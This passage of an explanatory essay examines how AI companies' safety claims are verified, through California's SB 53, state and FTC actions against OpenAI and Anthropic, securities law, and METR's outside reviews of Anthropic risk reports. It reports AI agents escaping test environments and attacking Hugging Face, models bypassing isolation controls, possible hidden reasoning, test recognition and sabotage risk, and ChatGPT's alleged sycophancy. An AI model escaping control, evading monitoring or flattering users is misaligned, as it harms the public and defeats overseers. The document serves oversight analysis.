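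OpenAI's outside directors had few chances for those conversations. Sutskever said he had seldom spoken to Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he raised his concerns, although all three sat on the same board. If directors had regularly met Murati, Kwon and the safety staff separately, they might have found the conflicting accounts months earlier and wouldn't have needed to rely on one colleague's screenshots.

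Comparing accounts is most useful for deciding which records to request. When Toner asked for proof of the three approvals, she got an answer that didn't depend on anyone's memory or motives. The directors could have done the same for GPT-4 Turbo, the model in Murati's account, since the panel should have had a record of any review. But in his deposition, about two years after he recommended dismissing Altman, Sutskever said he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the panel.

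## Laws against misleading safety statements by AI companies

When OpenAI's directors began to doubt what Sam Altman was telling them in 2023, no American law dealt specifically with misleading statements about the dangers of advanced AI. California enacted one in September 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, and it took effect in January 2026. Regulators have also used older consumer protection laws against AI companies, and securities law applies once a company sells shares to the public.

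### What SB 53 says

The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its own safety framework. The ban doesn't apply to a statement the company made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

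That exception applies only if a statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. It does not cover a chief executive who says a model passed its safety review while knowing that it failed. If the model passed only because staff removed a test, the statement is true but could still be misleading. An executive who sincerely believes a favourable reading of an ambiguous result has acted in good faith, but the state can still argue that the belief was unreasonable. The law is more lenient towards honest mistakes than the securities rules for registration statements, under which an innocent false statement of fact can create liability.

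SB 53's ban covers only false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain model behavior, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control. Even a serious false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers would fall outside the ban.

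Large developers also have to provide information:

- They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
- When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
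- They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. (Smaller frontier developers must do this too.)

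A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators should still be able to find it even if they start late.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check what they say. It calls the law a critical first step but says California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Two of the report's 13 writers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, one to Anthropic and one to the Office of Emergency Services.

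### Following one false claim to a penalty

Suppose the invented AI company from earlier sections releases its model with a report that says, "The model passed every biological weapons test in our framework." The model had failed one of those tests twice, and staff dropped the test before the third run. To win a penalty, the state would need evidence on several points.

| What the state must establish | What it already has | What it would have to obtain |
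|---|---|---|
| SB 53's penalties apply to the company | Perhaps some public revenue figures | Accounts, and records of the computing power used in training |
| The company made a statement about catastrophic risk | The published report | Nothing more |
| The statement was false or misleading | The company's own summary of the results | Logs from all three runs, including the dropped test |
| The difference was material | The published framework | An expert's opinion of how much the dropped test mattered |
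| The statement wasn't both sincere and reasonable | Nothing | Emails, notes and testimony about who dropped the test and why |

(The law doesn't spell out which side has to prove the last point.)

The state automatically receives only what the company has written about itself. The incident reports wouldn't reveal a failed test, because failing a test isn't a critical safety incident. The confidential summaries wouldn't either, because they cover internal use and the same company prepares them. An official who read everything SB 53 requires the company to submit would have no particular reason to suspect that a test was missing. The attorney general could subpoena the logs, but would first need some reason to look.

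Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. The false report might count as one violation and the failure to follow the framework as another, for a total of up to $2 million. That is about 0.4% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they could break the ban on false statements without facing this penalty.

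### Protection for whistleblowers

That missing tip would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who report either a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. An employee could therefore report the misleading claim about the dropped test as a violation, without having to show that the model was dangerous. The developer also can't use a contract to stop these employees from reporting either one.

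If the employee sues, they must first show that their report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

Directors also benefit, because large developers must let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. A complaint that the chief executive had misled the board should therefore reach the other directors without the company having to show it to the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had no such reporting system in 2023 and relied on screenshots from a colleague.

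But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who saw the test disappear might not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections apply to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to reports made to journalists or independent evaluators. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

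SB 53 offers no financial reward, although the evidence from corporate fraud suggests that rewards do more than job protection to bring employees forward.

### Accusations under SB 53 so far

The two best-known accusations that a company broke SB 53 are against OpenAI and came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. California doesn't appear to have won a penalty under the law yet.

The first accusation came in February 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with that rating, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have used them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long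 periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive way to measure this independence and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The good-faith exception wouldn't necessarily settle this dispute, because it protects statements, and SB 53 separately penalises a large developer for not complying with its own framework. A company that sincerely misread its own rules might have a defence against a charge of making a misleading statement, but could still face a penalty for breaking them.

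The September accusation was easier for outsiders to check. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework to meet the law's requirements. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three for each risk. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It did assess them under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach.

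Anyone can check that the reports omit the tiers, but the omission doesn't show that OpenAI failed to do the assessments or that the law required it to publish them in that form. The public can't resolve the February accusation from published documents, because the answer depends on what the model could do and which safeguards OpenAI had in place. California's attorney general declined in February to confirm or deny any investigation.

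SB 53 also didn't cover a serious event in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI later proposed expanding California's requirements (Fortune, 2026).

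### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so the state doesn't have to show a risk of 50 deaths.

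The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. Bonta says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the two-and-a-half-day attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If the state can prove those facts, it can compare a specific claim with specific records. But "strict control" is vague, and OpenAI may have had controls it sincerely thought were strict.

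Bonta also accuses OpenAI of holding back information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators after publicly disclosing only 27. This is one of the clearest examples so far of what officials can learn by demanding information. But the difference alone doesn't prove deception, because OpenAI might have used a broader definition when it answered the state, or found more cases after it published the first number. An investigator would want the company's incident log, showing when staff discovered each case, and the exact wording of the public disclosure.

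By its own account, the state doesn't have that log. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but had received none when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* was published. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. It said it was adding more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

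OpenAI also said that the incident did not affect customer data. Hugging Face said the attackers accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's statement might think no company's customer data was affected. A director could clear this up by asking whose customers OpenAI meant.

California is seeking court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, as well as penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would add up to SB 53's $1 million, and a statement on a popular website can reach millions of people. How a court counts violations could therefore matter more than the size of each penalty. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

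### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead, which would be the hardest thing to prove.

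The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their agents escaped from tests and carried out cyberattacks. The investigation also included METR, an independent evaluator, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026).

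On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. An agency spokesperson later confirmed this (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and an unnamed source said the agency planned to make top executives testify (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to a spokesperson (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but didn't name them.

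The FTC was sensible to ask for both marketing material and incident records, because a deception case has to show both what the company told people and what was true. It also made sense to ask for documents before testimony, because questioning people with evidence in hand has worked well in experiments. But the demands were only 12 days apart, so the FTC may not have had many of the documents when it asked executives to testify.

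Anthropic has responded mainly through the filing for its share offering, which warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and force it to change its models. The filing also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of the company's positions on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The demand for testimony arrived on the day the company began pitching the offering to investors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force, so Anthropic's worry is plausible. A politically motivated investigation can still find a real deception, but companies that expect hostile treatment may volunteer less information to the agency.

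The FTC hasn't publicly accused either company of a specific false statement. The agency is using these demands to gather evidence and could close the investigation without filing a lawsuit.

### Suits by other states

On the same day the FTC demanded documents, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of lying when it claimed ChatGPT was safe. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also raised the hacking incidents.

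Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that they concealed serious risks and that the company suppressed internal warnings (Fortune, 2026). The Florida Attorney General wants the court to hold Altman personally liable, which is unusual. Personal liability could matter for candour because SB 53's penalties fall on the company, so an executive who gained from a false statement could leave shareholders to pay for it.

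OpenAI said in response to the eight suits that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system could be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

To prove deception, the states have to identify what OpenAI told users and show that it was misleading, not only that ChatGPT harmed people. A conversation in which ChatGPT gave dangerous advice would contradict a promise that this never happens, but not a statement that OpenAI tries to prevent it. Any internal tests of how often ChatGPT gave such advice would be stronger evidence, because a court could compare the results with OpenAI's public assurances. None of these allegations has been proved.

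### What changes when a company sells shares

A company faces much stricter rules for a registration statement, which it files before selling shares to the public, than for a blog post. If the document contains a material false statement of fact, even an innocent one, investors who bought shares in the offering can sue the company, its directors, and the executives who signed the document.

Directors, unlike the company, can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A director of an AI company therefore has a personal financial reason to ask for the test logs before the company files.

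Investors who sue for fraud over statements made outside a securities offering, such as answers on an earnings call, generally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

The Supreme Court's *Omnicare* ruling governs opinions in registration statements. Courts also recognise vague promotion, or "puffery", which they usually consider too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. These invented examples show how the rules might apply to safety claims:

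| Statement | Type | When the company could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| "Outside experts tested the model for six weeks." | Fact | The experts had two weeks |
| "We believe the risk of catastrophic harm is low." | Opinion | Executives didn't believe it, or left out that their own safety team had concluded the opposite |
| "We are deeply committed to safety." | Vague promotion | Rarely |
| "Our models could escape our control." | Warning | A serious escape had already happened and the company didn't disclose it |

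The last row reflects cases in which companies described a risk as hypothetical after it had come true. In 2021, for example, a federal appeals court let investors pursue claims that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had failed to update its risk warnings after discovering a privacy flaw.

Whether a statement counts as fact or promotion can also depend on what the company knows. The SEC brought a case over Boeing's claim that the 737 MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown. The claim sounds like ordinary promotion, but the SEC found that Boeing made it after identifying a safety problem with the plane's software.

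Anthropic's registration statement is the first big example from a company that mainly develops frontier AI. It has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. It also warns investors that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An amended version, filed on 10 November, says a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry can cover.

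A commentary by The State of AI argues that such warnings used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out as the safety-conscious AI company, whereas it is legally liable for the warnings in a prospectus. That's true, but liability also gives a company good reason to include as many warnings as possible, because investors can't easily complain that they weren't told about a risk the company listed. Even if the warning about humanity's survival is sincere, a director can't learn from it whether last month's model passed its tests.

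Securities law protects investors, not the public. A false safety claim creates liability only if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and investors can usually recover money only if the shares lose value. A company could therefore mislead investors and the public about a dangerous model and owe its shareholders nothing if the share price went up.

### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Her office said at the time that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

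Under the EU AI Act's timetable, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power in August 2026 to enforce the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models.

| | California | New York, as announced at signing | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Attorney general can sue over false statements | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests |
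| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk |
| Access to the model itself | None under SB 53 | None announced | The AI Office can demand access to evaluate it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with €10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be €300 million. The AI Office's power to demand access to the model may be even more valuable, because it could run its own tests instead of relying on the company's summary. But testing the model wouldn't show that staff had dropped a test from an earlier review. To find that out, the AI Office would have to know which documents to request from the company.

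### Does liability make companies more honest or just quieter?

The argument for liability is that companies will lie less if lying costs more. The deterrent effect depends on the penalty, the chance of getting caught and what the company gains from the lie. Suppose an AI company has $500 million in annual revenue, and a false safety claim lets it avoid delaying a release by a week. If the delay would have cost it a tenth of that week's revenue, the lie is worth about $960,000. An estimated one-third of frauds at large companies are discovered. Even if the state caught false safety claims at that rate, a $1 million penalty would cost the company only about $333,000 per lie on average.

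California probably catches far fewer than a third of misleading safety statements, because outsiders see so little of AI companies' testing. SB 53's penalty alone therefore seems too small to deter someone determined to lie. The law may deter lying mainly through the bad publicity, further lawsuits and investor questions that follow an accusation. Personal liability could also deter executives, even if the fine is too small to matter to the company.

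Critics reply that a company can avoid making false statements by saying less. SB 53 gives companies a reason to do this because they write the frameworks that the state enforces. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law basically asks a company to choose a voluntary safety plan and be honest about it. A promise to run 12 named tests is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing." After February's dispute, a careful lawyer might well advise an AI company to make its next framework less specific.

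Plaintiffs can also cite candid warnings against the companies that issue them. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, largely on the ground that the companies are building something they admit is dangerous. The complaint quotes public warnings by Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also quotes the insurance warning from Anthropic's filing, which the company had amended that same week. Executives at other companies may conclude that it's safer not to put a number on the risk.

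Nobody has yet measured whether SB 53 has made companies more honest or less forthcoming. The law has been in force for less than a year, and 2026 also brought much more powerful models and a series of hacking incidents, either of which could have changed what companies say. Researchers could compare the number of specific, checkable claims in each company's safety reports before and after January 2026. Counting pages wouldn't be enough, because a long list of possible dangers can contain very little about what the company did.

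I think the critics are right about voluntary statements, but their argument is weaker where the law requires disclosure. A large developer can't respond to SB 53 by omitting its risk assessments, because it has to publish summaries of them, but it decides how detailed those summaries are. California could require each summary to list every test the company had planned, every test it ran, and any it dropped and why. A company that left out the failed biological weapons test would then be making a false statement about a simple fact, which an investigator could check against the logs. The state would still need someone to obtain those logs, and for now most outside checking depends on companies voluntarily giving evaluators access.

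## METR's reviews of frontier AI companies' safety claims

Much of the most detailed outside checking has come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their systems. Since October 2025 it has published reviews of several Anthropic risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is at a stated level. METR has also assessed four companies at once, and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating how much AI is speeding up the company's research. These reviews are the closest thing we have to a test of what outside verification can achieve.

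METR usually judges both a company's conclusion and the argument for it, and the two verdicts can differ. Suppose an AI company reports that its new model is safe because it passed a biological weapons test. An evaluator finds that the test was useless, but also that the model knows too little biology to help anyone build such a weapon. The evaluator would agree that the risk is low but reject the argument. If the chief executive told the board only that "the evaluator agreed with us", that would be true, but the directors wouldn't learn that the company had no working test for its next model.

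### A trial run in October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own that led to a catastrophe. A model might, for example, secretly undermine safety research. The argument relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models at the time: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

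For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft review by its internal critics, and answered questions in writing and on calls. METR gave the company a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers.

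METR then tried to check those answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could also contact other employees privately. METR interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak evidence that the answers were accurate. If one relevant employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one employee at random would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and interviewing ten would have about a 65% chance.

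METR got its most useful result by asking a follow-up question. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic initially told METR that it had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

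The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, since the company corrected it. But the correction depended on Anthropic being willing to investigate and report what it found. A company determined to hide something could have repeated its first answer, and METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for its newer models.

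METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues. METR still thought the report was overconfident in places. For example, Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test without writing anything about it, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

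Because METR had read both versions of the report, it could also tell the public that Anthropic had marked all its redactions and had reasonable grounds for them. One set of redacted facts mattered to METR's conclusion, so Anthropic summarised them in the public version at METR's request.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR (2026) published the next review in March, covering two versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model. It published a more critical review in May.

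METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI able to do AI researchers' jobs could produce much more powerful successors before anyone knows how to control them.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of its ability to work independently that the tests no longer showed much about what it couldn't do. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it met the threshold.

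METR obtained the survey questions and details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, and found several problems:

- The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
- The survey's introduction said that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic messaged those employees to clarify what they meant, but didn't do the same for employees whose answers implied a low risk.
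- After the follow-up, one of the five still hadn't directly answered the question, but the summary counted that person as a no.

The first problem alone makes the result nearly useless as evidence that the risk is very low. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and the company could have accurately reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

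METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic itself told METR about the missing answer, explaining that the employee "was clearly answering something different". A director could have found the same problem by asking for the 16 completed surveys.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, so it wrote one review of the report as it stood in April and another that accounted for the expected changes. METR published both and recommended that people read the original. This is good practice, because otherwise a company could fix its errors before publication and readers would never know that the evaluator had found them.

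METR judged that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research.

Directors deciding whether to release Opus 4.6 wouldn't have had those months of public use to reassure them, so a later finding that the risk was low is a poor guide to whether a board had enough evidence when it decided.

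METR also thought Anthropic was asking too narrow a question. Even if AI couldn't fully replace researchers, it might run all the experiments while people chose what to study, which could still speed up progress enormously. This became the main issue in METR's work at Anthropic that autumn.

### Four companies in one report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR did its own assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of reviewing one company's argument.

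In the report, METR assessed whether agents had the means to cause harm, a motive to try and an opportunity to get away with it. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, and shared non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR said that, unless the report noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

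Any company could have withdrawn without METR revealing that it had taken part, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report. If six companies had joined and two had dropped out after reading alarming private reports, the public would have seen the same four names. The option to withdraw secretly may have persuaded cautious companies to join, but it means that readers can't assume the four are typical or learn anything from another company's absence.

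### Agreement without much confidence

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was less favourable to the company than February's. It disclosed that bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats for eleven months, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing many things it didn't have to, some of them alarming, on the assumption that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

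Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Volunteering unwelcome facts is a large part of candour, but nobody can confirm by reading the public report that Anthropic did so.

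The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

Limited capabilities are a temporary reason for reassurance. A board can tolerate some doubt about a model's aims if the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but once a much stronger model is ready, the same doubt might be a good reason not to release it. A director who remembered only that METR had agreed the risk was low could easily miss this change.

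The reviewers also judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version. Even a careful reader of everything Anthropic published would have come away with too favourable an impression of its monitoring.

### Six evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started. The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

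Six METR staff have this access. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can redact information in set categories, but METR may say publicly that material was redacted and whether this affected its findings. This is a big improvement on the October review, whose reviewers had much less access and had agreed to their terms before the announcement.

METR had already begun a more thorough investigation by then. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

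On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. One index of Anthropic's models gave 1.9 times, but METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

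METR seems to have learned something from its access that it couldn't have worked out from public information. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR used the same access to check what Anthropic said about automated research in its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, another METR researcher, went further and wrote that, in her own reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

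### What the private version added

The August report also shows how a public statement can be defensible and still leave out what a reader most needs. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared how the public and private versions described the effect of AI on Anthropic's research:

| Public version | Private version |
|---|---|
| AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The central estimate was just below 2 |
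| | Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low |
| | But "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement doesn't look like a lie, because it matched Anthropic's central estimate and the company believed the real figure was probably lower. However, "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds as though the company was confident it hadn't reached that point, when it privately thought it might have. A director could have caught the difference by asking how sure the company was that the figure was below two.

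An outside reader with the private document is well placed to find this kind of problem. METR only had to compare the two versions and ask which facts would have changed a reader's impression, which didn't require knowing what any executive was thinking.

### The missing evidence

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice near the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

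That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help competitors do the same, which could make the danger worse. But publishing the account would also weaken Anthropic's commercial advantage, so readers can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety.

METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than leaving the omissions unmarked, because a regulator can see roughly what to ask for. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having, and he supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

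The redactions matter more because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its accuracy, whereas with a simple count of failed tests they would only have had to trust METR to copy the number correctly.

Cotra (2026) had warned about this some six weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outsiders will always have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to see enough evidence to reach their own conclusions, because otherwise they can't tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one. She also thought the claims AI companies make about losing control of their models were mostly too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators could do more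 good by producing new evidence than by checking those claims.

The companies' control over publication has varied, as has what they removed:

| METR publication | Company's control over it | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Checked it for confidential information before publication | Nothing |
| May 2026 review | Could redact it or veto publication | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report | Each company approved its own non-public evidence | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted |
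| October 2026 review | Could redact it or veto publication | Nothing |
| November 2026 assessment | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

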